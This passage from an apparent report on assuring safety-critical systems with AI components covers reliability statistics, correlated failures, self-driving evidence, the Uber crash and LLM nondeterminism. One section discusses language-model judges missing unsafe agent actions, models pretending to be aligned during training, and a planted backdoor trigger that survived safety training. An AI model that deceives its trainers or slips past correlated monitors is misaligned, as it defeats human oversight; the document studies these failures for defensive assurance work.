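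Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the lowest failure rate engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect. They reject the idea of a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, which people often cite the papers above to prove. Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests feasible. As the number of tests grows, the main doubt shifts to the test equipment and to the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each answer was right.

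The oracle and the choice of tests usually limit how much a neural network can be tested. A computer can run 30,000 images through a network quickly, but people have to collect images that match real use and label them correctly. Testing the reactor trip takes only 600 demands, but these must be runaway reactions of the same kinds and in the same proportions as the plant would produce. The plant might have only one in 10 years, so the engineers would have to simulate them, and their confidence in the trip could not exceed their confidence in the simulator.

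According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the software part of IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly for validation at SIL 4, but another part states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Giving credit for what engineers already know

The formula uses only the test results. Engineers usually know more, and Bayesian inference lets them combine this knowledge with the results. They state how likely they consider each possible failure rate, then revise these probabilities as results come in. But they find it hard to state a probability for every possible rate. With conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), they state only one or two probabilities and assume the worst about the rest.

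*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of an expert who is 99% sure that a system fails on no more than one demand in 2,000. In the worst case consistent with this belief, there is a 99% chance that the system fails at exactly that rate and a 1% chance that it fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about one in 95, nearly all of it from the possibility that the system always fails. Fifty demands without a failure rule out that possibility and make a very bad system unlikely, so the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand falls to about one in 1,700. By testing alone, engineers would need about 4,600 failure-free demands to be 99% confident that the system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000.

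The expert in this example cannot claim a failure rate below one in 2,000, however many more tests succeed, because the method assumes the worst about anything the expert has not specified. To claim a lower rate, the expert has to start with some belief that the system might have no faults, which each successful test then strengthens. Such a starting belief is reasonable for a short program with a mathematical proof of correctness.

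Bloomfield and Rushby use this form of CBI to explain how regulators can justifiably approve airliners. If engineers are 95% confident that conventional assurance has removed every dangerous fault, and the system then runs for some period without failing, they can expect it to run without failing for ten times as long again. Engineers can also build up the aircraft's billion hours of assurance in stages, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. If the few aircraft in service will fly 100,000 hours in the first year, 10,000 hours of testing without failure is enough to begin, and a first year without failure then supports a claim about the next.

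Most of the confidence comes from the initial belief. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior knowledge would put the chance of the system running without failure for a further ten times the test period at one in 11. An observer who starts out 95% sure that the system has no faults would put the chance at 96% or more, but it was already 95% or more before the test.

Engineers can hardly hold that belief about a perception network, because everyone expects it to make some mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI components may not qualify for CBI because traditional assurance does not suit them. A good record with earlier projects is a weak substitute. Even if a development method has produced 20 successful systems out of 20, the next has a one in 22 chance of falling short by Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, which assumes that the next project resembles the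 others.

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is more promising for modest reliability targets. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies it to self-driving cars and concludes that it can provide enough confidence when the requirements are not extreme, but that ultra-high reliability would require very strong prior beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to records that contain a few failures, which suits learned components better than requiring a failure-free record.

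### Building the figure from measurements of the parts

Werling and colleagues at BMW use a framework for their motorway traffic-jam system that measures the uncertainty in each component and calculates how it affects the vehicle. They use it instead of building a car and then driving it until the mileage proves it safe, a plan they call the "Approval Trap".

In their simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a lidar and a radar) detect the person in time. In 1,000 representative encounters, one sensor misses nobody, another misses one person and the third misses two. To avoid giving the first sensor a failure rate of zero, the engineers add one to each sensor's misses and two to the number of encounters, which gives estimates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The car fails to brake when at least two sensors miss the same person, which happens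 about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters if the sensors fail independently. Engineers who tested only the complete car would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate.

The hundredfold saving comes from assuming the sensors are independent, which Werling and colleagues do only for a first analysis. The full framework separately examines dependence between the sensors, models how performance changes with conditions, simulates the car in many hazardous scenarios, and tests which uncertainties most affect the estimated risk. After release, BMW monitors the cars in service.

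This is the best counterexample to the regulators' statement, because the framework supported the approval of a real product containing learned components. BMW made the problem much easier by restricting the system to slow motorway traffic, where engineers can list most of what might happen. They could not do this for a car that drives anywhere.

### What 271 million miles of driving have measured

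With enough cars, a company can also measure the rate directly. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, of the American research institute RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive. Road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so by the formula above, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) cites Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars, because test fleets would need tens or hundreds of years to drive that far.

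Waymo's robotaxis have now covered almost that distance. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
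| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The human figures come from police reports and estimates of traffic in the same areas. They cover passenger vehicles and exclude motorways. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and counts crashes regardless of fault. It raises the human figure for injuries to allow for crashes not reported to the police, but does not do this for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those two comparisons probably favour the human drivers. Waymo compiles the comparison itself, but it uses crash reports it must file with the federal regulator and publishes the data for others to check.

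Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo acknowledges that the figures include little or no driving in snow and do not adjust for the time of day. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures compare the cars with current traffic rather than with a careful driver. Human staff can also advise the cars remotely in unusual situations. These points limit where the result applies, but they seem unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference in serious crashes.

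There is much less evidence about the worst outcomes. Waymo's percentages imply three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.032 per million miles, which is still less than a sixth of the human rate. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that upper figure would mean one such crash in about 1.2 million hours, roughly 800 times the rate that regulators accept for catastrophic failures of airliners.

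Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would have to be free of deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo would need 3 billion miles without a death to show that its cars had a rate of one death per billion miles, which would make them about ten times safer than human drivers. Its fleet added about 50 million miles in the three months to June, so at that pace it would reach 3 billion around 2040. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the public to demand cars at least 100 times safer than human drivers, and showing that would take ten times as many miles.

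Waymo's crash record is less useful for setting a component's failure rate because it covers the whole service, including the maps, the conventional software and the remote staff. It does not show how often the perception network misses a pedestrian. Waymo also could collect the record only by putting the cars on public roads. The company decides whether new software is safe enough before it has that data, using a separate set of tests and a safety case, and later uses the crash data to check the process.

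### How a measured rate stops being true

A measured failure rate applies to only one version of the component. Littlewood and Strigini warn that programmers may introduce a new fault when they correct an old one, and that there is no limit to how much worse the program could become. Retraining a network carries the same risk on a larger scale, because it can change every output. Waymo's figures combine many software releases, which is reasonable for judging the service over time but makes them less informative about the latest release.

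Suppose a company drives 200 million miles a year and retrains its model every two months (the figures are illustrative). Each version covers about 33 million miles. If a version has no serious crashes, the company can be 95% confident that its serious-crash rate is below 0.09 per million miles, less than half the human rate in Waymo's comparison. But human drivers would cover the same distance without a fatal accident about 70% of the time, so the absence of deaths would be very weak evidence of safety. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions of conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) that carry evidence over from the old version to the new one. These extensions help only if the engineers have good reason to believe that the change improved safety or at least did not reduce it.

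The failure rate also depends on the environment. CNSC, ONR and NRC describe a vision model that monitors an auxiliary building of a power station for fire and is then installed in a room full of safety equipment. Its past performance may not carry over if the lighting, the equipment or the kinds of fire differ. The effect of location can be large. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Conditions can also change over time in the same place, for instance as a camera ages. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another, even for ordinary software.

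A component with a low average failure rate can still have rare failures with terrible consequences. In San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the person under a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby note that Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, perhaps partly because of how it first responded. Counting minor collisions would have given little warning of such an accident. Engineers have to look for these accidents through hazard analysis, because the test data may never include them.

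Finally, the formula requires independent tests, and camera data rarely provide them. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 30,000 images in under 17 minutes. If the network detects a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably detect the same person in the next, so counting every image as an independent test would greatly overstate the evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adapts CBI to this problem by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. Assessors can use this method to examine how dependence affects a claim, but it cannot make up for a lack of variety in the tests. A measured failure rate also doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker chooses the inputs.

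### Why a confidence score does not fill the gap

Many networks attach a score to each answer, such as "pedestrian, 0.98". Adelard warns against treating such scores as probabilities, so 0.98 should not be read as a 2% chance of error. The network is trained to match the labels in its training data, and the calculation of the score does not check whether the current image resembles those data.

An experiment by Bloomfield and colleagues shows how a network's confidence scores can mislead. They tested an automated golf cart indoors by placing a panel in front of it with a printed picture of a car surrounded by a lot of blank white space. The network often classified the whole panel as a bed. It frequently detected "car" as well, but with lower confidence. The researchers thought the network had learned to associate such shapes with different surroundings. They suggested removing "bed" from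 the possible answers, which would make "car" the top answer without changing the network's weights. The ranking therefore depended partly on which labels the designers had offered, and a higher score did not mean a more reliable detection.

Engineers can calibrate the scores by checking how often answers with a given score are right. If 98% of the answers scored 0.98 are correct, the score is a measured frequency for that test set. It then has the same weaknesses as any other measured rate, including its dependence on the environment. Engineers also still need a lot of data. To show that answers scored 0.9999 are wrong no more than once in 10,000, they need about 30,000 independent answers with that score and no errors among them.

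### What engineers do without a number

When engineers cannot justify a failure rate for a component, they can limit what it is able to do, as with the limiter on the reactor's cooling valve. They still have to establish what the component could affect, but they no longer need to know how often it is wrong.

They can also assume that the component always fails when needed. If the reactor's owner installs a network to give early warning of a runaway reaction, the team can set the network's failure probability to 1 and rely on the 170 °C trip for the full risk reduction. The network may well prevent some accidents, but the team doesn't count them in the safety case. If the network is good, this understates the system's safety, so the team may prefer to claim a small risk reduction that it can test. Thirty representative and independent successes would support a failure probability of one in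 10.

The designers of Sizewell B did something similar with conventional software. They originally needed the computer-based primary protection system to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. As Bishop and colleagues recount, a review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the simpler secondary system could support a stronger reliability claim. Extensive statistical testing later confirmed with high confidence that the primary system met this less demanding target.

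Sometimes a system has to rely on its AI component for safety, as when a car must avoid a sideways collision at a junction. If nobody can demonstrate the required reliability, Littlewood and Strigini think the honest options are to deploy the system while admitting that confidence in its safety is limited, or not to deploy it. A regulator could also set a less demanding target for the system's early years. They regard that as a political decision about acceptable risk, and think it better to make it openly than to claim more than the technical evidence can prove.

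## Whether layers of defence fail independently

Engineers who cannot show that one layer is reliable enough usually add another. They then multiply the two risk reductions, as the reactor's team did for the trip and the relief valve. This assumes that a failure of one layer makes a failure of the other no more likely. Anyone who multiplies the failure rates of an AI component and its monitor makes the same assumption, as does anyone who counts a second AI as a separate check on the first.

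### How a shared cause spoils the multiplication

Suppose, for illustration, that two layers each fail on one demand in 1,000. If they fail independently, they fail together on one demand in a million. But if a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a power cut, that cause alone makes them fail together on one demand in 10,000. That is about 100 times as often as if the layers failed independently.

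The shared fraction of the failures is called the beta factor, β. If each layer fails with probability *p*, the probability that both fail is approximately:

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The table applies this to layers that each fail once in 1,000 demands. The last column adds a third layer and assumes that the shared cause disables all three.

| Beta factor | Two layers fail together | Three layers fail together |
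| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Once in 1,000,000 demands | Once in 1,000,000,000 demands |
| 0.1% | Once in 500,000 | Once in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | Once in 91,000 | Once in 100,000 |
| 10% | Once in 9,900 | Once in 10,000 |

With a beta factor of 10%, the third layer adds almost nothing. Making both original layers ten times more reliable would make the pair only ten times more reliable, when it would be a hundred times more reliable if the layers failed independently.

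Shared causes increase the failure rate by the largest factor when the layers are reliable. If a tenth of the reactor trip's failures also disabled the relief valve, the vessel would burst about once in 10,500 years instead of once in 20,000. The rate only about doubles because the valve would have failed on a tenth of demands anyway. Sizewell B had two much more reliable layers, with a joint target of one failure in 10 million demands. If the better layer failed once in 10,000 demands and a tenth of those failures also disabled the other, the pair would fail once in 100,000 demands, which is 100 times the target rate.

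Two layers that share no parts, such as a power supply, can also fail together because some demands are hard for both. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses a model of this that Eckhardt and Lee developed for conventional software. In this model, the probability that both layers fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities plus a covariance, which measures how far the demands that are hard for one layer are also hard for the other.

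Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each layer fails on one hard demand in 10 and never on an easy one. Each layer then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. Both layers fail together on one hard demand in 100, which is one demand in 10,000 overall. A beta factor of 10% gives the same result, but here an engineer who inspected both layers would find no common part to remove.

The covariance can also be negative. If fog is hard for a camera but easy for a radar, and the radar's hard cases are easy for the camera, the two will fail together less often than independent layers would. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that engineers could, in principle, achieve this by deliberately choosing different methods.

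Checking whether two particular layers fail independently is difficult. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must be extremely reliable. To show with 95% confidence that two layers fail together no more than once in a million demands, engineers would need about three million demands without a joint failure. That is as many as they would need to test the pair as a single system, a test they had hoped to avoid by multiplying the layers' separate failure probabilities.

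### Programs that people wrote separately

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to get independent failures from N-version programming. Several people or teams write the same program without consulting one another, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported a large experiment testing whether such programs fail independently.

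Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program took up to 100 simulated radar points and decided whether to launch an interceptor, using 15 conditions such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given size. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million test cases and compared their answers with those of a reference program. They counted a program as failing a test case if any of its 241 results was wrong.

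Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on only about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any one of the points is either 0° or 180°, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

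Separating the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment more thoroughly would probably not have helped much. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. The student with the most experience of real-time programming also made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that compilers and testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

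Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it never works. Some supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

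### Programs that language models wrote

N-version programming was also expensive, because a company had to pay to have the same program written several times. Language models have largely removed this cost, so researchers have started to ask whether programs written by these models fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with the original specification. They used 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 initial tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had not blamed the specification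 for the shared faults they found. On either explanation, the programs failed together because of something they shared, either the problem itself or its description.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average for a group of three would have been below one.

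The groups also varied widely around this average. With voting, 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three (about two thirds) had no observed failures. The other 5,452 averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than a single program. An engineer would need extensive testing to find out which kind of group a particular system had.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks. They asked twelve language models to solve 224 programming problems in five programming languages, using three styles of instruction. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then combined the rest into groups of three or five that voted on each answer.

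Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. Nogueira and colleagues calculated that reliability would have reached roughly 0.95 if the programs had failed independently. Voting achieved 44% of that possible improvement, and groups of three achieved almost the same share, 43%. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%.

Which tests a program failed depended much more on the choice of model than on the programming language, and hardly at all on the style of instruction. Even asking for an unconventional solution made little difference. Programs that looked different could still fail the same tests. Shared failures were most common on unusual inputs, such as the largest value a problem allowed. This is a particular concern for safety, because a protective layer often has to work in unusual conditions.

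The exact figures will not apply to today's best models. Nogueira and colleagues used older and smaller models, such as GPT-4.1-mini, and left out problems that nearly all programs had solved or failed. It is also unclear whether better models will fail more independently. In Nogueira and colleagues' results, the stronger models shared fewer failures with other models but still repeated their own. Ghanem cites contrary evidence from Goel and colleagues, who found that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable.

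### AI that checks other AI

Companies also use language models as monitors, for example to approve or block the proposed actions of an AI agent (a language model that can take actions through software tools). *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested such checks on 1,119 labelled agent actions, without an attacker who adapted to them. A layer of fixed rules and one language-model judge together missed 1.3% of the actions they should have blocked, close to the 1.4% expected if the two layers failed independently. Two language-model judges together missed 5.2%, compared with an expected 1.1%. Adding a different kind of check can therefore be more useful than adding a second language-model judge.

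IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying software, requires an independent examiner to be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Ghanem points out that two companies can meet all three conditions and still use the same language model, or models trained on much of the same public code. If the developer's model tends to produce a certain kind of flaw, the examiner's model may tend to miss it.

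Ghanem proposes measuring this directly by recording how often the examiner's tool misses flaws that the developer's tool produced, and how often it misses similar flaws that someone else planted. As an illustration, if it misses 20% of the developer's flaws and 5% of the planted ones, the pair lets through four times as many flaws as independent tools would. Engineers have to repeat the measurement for each pair of tools, because an examiner's tool could be independent of one developer's tool but not of another's. Ghanem notes that nobody has yet measured whether models from one family fail together across writing, defending and attacking software, and treats the idea that they do as a hypothesis.

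*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same reasoning to alignment techniques, which developers use to make an AI system behave as people intend. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both describe defence in depth as part of their approach to safety. Dung and Mai show how much the protection depends on the techniques failing independently. Ten techniques that each fail one time in 10 would all fail together one time in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but one time in 10 if they always failed in the same circumstances.

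They compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are relatively cheap to add to current models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. A variant uses ratings from another AI, and weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge all three vulnerable to the same five conditions:

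- The model's abilities become very great or increase suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave in many other ways.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour during training does not carry over to new situations.

A company that used all three techniques would therefore have less protection than one would expect from three. Dung and Mai cite one experiment in which training methods failed together. Hubinger and colleagues planted a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave, and three standard methods, including training on human feedback, failed to remove it.

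Dung and Mai consider other combinations more promising, such as representation engineering with AI debate. Representation engineering alters patterns inside the model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. They judge it vulnerable to early pretence and poor generalisation, but not to the other conditions. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which might expose a model that is only pretending. If both techniques were used, poor generalisation would be the only condition under which both fail. But Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general system trained through debate, and nobody has shown that the two techniques work well together.

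The analysis identifies possible common causes of failure but does not measure how often they would occur. Each entry is a judgement, mostly based on theory, about whether a technique could fail under certain conditions. Even if two techniques are vulnerable to a deceptive model, one might still catch most of the cases the other misses. Some of the judgements are also unsettled. For example, the summary table treats a technique called iterated amplification as safe from deception and from collusion between models, but the text says it may be prone to both.

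Dung and Mai describe their work as exploratory. They leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, but suggest adding these is promising because such methods work so differently from the techniques they analyse. Their argument is a good reason not to count several training methods as independent layers, but it hardly applies to a conventional limiter or trip outside the model.

### A person as the last layer

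A human supervisor may not be an independent layer of defence, even though people and neural networks make different kinds of mistakes, because the supervisor can come to depend on the machine. This happened in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes the crash in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

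The test car was driving itself at night, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Its software had detected the woman with the bicycle but did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then, the car could not avoid her without braking harder than the software allowed. Uber's engineers had programmed the car to wait one second before braking in such cases, because they feared violent braking after false alarms. They relied on the operator to act during that second, but the car gave no warning when the second began. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before it.

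The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine closely because it usually works. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. The better such a system drives, the less often its supervisor has to intervene, and the harder it becomes to stay alert.

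The success of a car's software on ordinary trips can make its operator less attentive, and the usual calculation does not allow for this. Suppose an alert operator would miss one emergency in 100, the best figure in HSE's guidance. If the operator is looking away 34% of the time and misses every emergency that happens then, they miss about 35 in 100 overall. The operator then reduces the risk by a factor of less than 3 instead of 100. This can happen even if the software and the operator have no blind spot in common. The beta factor, which describes a shared cause of failure, does not capture this effect.

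Uber had also removed other layers. It originally put two people in each test car but later reduced this to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The car, a Volvo, came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

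After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, kept Volvo's braking available while its own system was driving, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds. These changes make the human layer more reliable, but Uber would still have to measure how attentive its operators are in practice before it could claim that the changes reduce risk by a particular amount.

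### When every component works as specified

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with Knight, later raised a more fundamental objection to this kind of analysis. She argues that accidents in complex systems can happen even when every component works as specified, because the components interact in ways their designers did not foresee. Engineers cannot prevent such an accident by making each component more reliable, and they cannot calculate its probability by multiplying failure rates, because no component has failed. Leveson therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system. In the hazard analysis method based on her work, engineers start with an action such as braking and ask when performing it, omitting it or mistiming it would be dangerous.

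The Tempe crash supports much of this argument. The car's records showed no sensor or driving system failure. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, as designed, so it could not calculate that she was crossing the road. It was also designed to delay braking, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off because Uber and Volvo had arranged it that way.

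The NTSB named the operator's failure to do her job as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and inadequate protection against complacency. An engineer following Leveson would ask why Uber relied so heavily on one person's constant attention, as well as why that person looked away.

Adding a layer of defence can create dangerous interactions. Volvo and Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking partly because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals. The car's brakes also had no way to prioritise commands if both systems sent them. Leaving Volvo's system on would therefore not have been enough to add the layer safely.

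Engineers who favour layering can reply that a protective layer can work without identifying the cause of the danger. The reactor's trip shuts off the feed at 170 °C whether a valve has stuck or every component is following a bad specification. Volvo's braking worked in the simulations without correcting the mistakes in Uber's software. Such a layer can prevent an accident that nobody foresaw, provided its specification covers the dangerous state and its sensors can detect it. Leveson's objection is therefore strongest against layers that all depend on the same assumption, such as that pedestrians use crosswalks.

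Layers of defence can still help when their failures are correlated. Bloomfield and colleagues review experiments on conventional software, including the one from 1986, and conclude that adding a second, different system makes failure 10 to 100 times less likely on average. Two layers that each fail once in 1,000 demands might then fail together once in 10,000 to 100,000. This is much better than a single layer, but much worse than the one in a million expected if the layers failed independently. The improvement is also only an average, and about a third of the voting groups that Ron and colleagues tested were no better than a single program. A safety case therefore needs evidence about the particular pair of layers it relies on.

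How engineers combine the layers also matters. Voting fails when most of the versions are wrong. If the system can stop safely, engineers can instead run two versions and make the system stop whenever their outputs differ. Knight and Leveson give the example of Swedish railway signals, which are controlled by two programs and turn red if the programs produce different results. This design is dangerous only when both programs make the same mistake, but it also stops trains unnecessarily when only one is wrong.

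Knight and Leveson did not want engineers to give up on using different designs. In 1986 they pointed out that hardware designers look for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them, and suggested that software engineers might need similar methods. For AI components, this would mean testing the layers on the same difficult cases. Bloomfield and colleagues found such a case with their automated golf cart, which had a laser sensor to detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In a laboratory test, the laser sometimes missed an obstacle there or misjudged its distance, a problem that had not appeared in simulation.

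Engineers also have to repeat such tests whenever they retrain a layer. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a neural network that detects attacks on computer networks, and its accuracy on about 170,600 test cases rose from 97.7% to 99%. But nearly half of the errors it made after retraining, 784 in all, were on cases it had previously got right. If another layer had also missed those cases, the two layers together would have offered less protection on them than before, even though the retrained neural network was more accurate overall.

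## What determinism guarantees and what it does not

Comparing a detector before and after retraining only works if each version gives the same answer when engineers run the same case again. Engineers call this property determinism, but they also use the word for two other things. For a network that watches the chemical reactor for a runaway reaction, the three meanings are:

- **Repeatability:** the same sensor readings always produce the same output.
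- **Robustness:** similar readings produce similar outputs, so the network does not change its mind because the temperature is 160.1 °C instead of 160.0 °C.
- **Deterministic safety analysis:** engineers assume that a listed fault, such as a loss of cooling water, has happened, and show that the plant survives it.

Conventional software standards such as IEC 61508 and DO-178C depend on repeatability, because a passed test is weak evidence of how the next run will go if the program may behave differently. Most newer documents also address robustness. Of the nine that Pavlitska and colleagues compare, all but ISO 26262 cover it, and ISO/IEC TR 24029 is devoted to assessing it in neural networks. UL 4600 also lists non-determinism as a difficulty with neural networks. Nuclear regulators require deterministic safety analysis, normally alongside an estimate of probabilities.

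### Why the same question can get different answers

A trained network is a long series of multiplications and additions with fixed weights, so the same input should always give the same output. Adelard expects this of AI components, as it does of any other software. But people who send the same question twice to a language model hosted on a company's servers often get two different answers.

Some of this variation is deliberate. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can often turn off this random choice by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that even then the results "will not be fully deterministic". Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 do not offer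 this option because they accept only the default temperature. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes how to fix the starting point of the random choices, but adds that "Determinism is not guaranteed".

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains the remaining variation, starting with rounding. Computers store most numbers in a neural network to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

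Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs these models, and every result was identical. Many engineers had blamed GPUs for differences in output between runs. A GPU has many cores working at once, and if each core added its result to the total as soon as it finished, the order would vary from run to run. The lab found that the calculations a language model uses to produce text rarely work this way.

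The order of the additions depends on other people's requests. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. With a large batch, each core can do all the additions for one request. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits a long sum among several cores and combines their subtotals, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The server would produce exactly the same outputs if it received the same requests in the same batches, but a single user can't control what everyone else sends.

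The differences are usually too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can change which one ranks first. The model then continues from a different text, and the two answers can diverge further.

Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, but such differences can matter more in other tasks. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

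The company rewrote the calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. The company measured the slowdown on a smaller model, which took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after some improvement.

A network that runs alone on a reactor's computer avoids this problem because it processes one set of readings at a time. Engineers still have to check that it gives the same results when it is run again on the same readings. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) describes a language model whose internal results matched exactly at only 30% of positions when the researchers reran it on the same machine. The usual setting for repeatable results did not help. The researchers traced the mismatches to one software library, and when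 they disabled it, every position matched and the model ran no slower.

### How far repeatable software has spread

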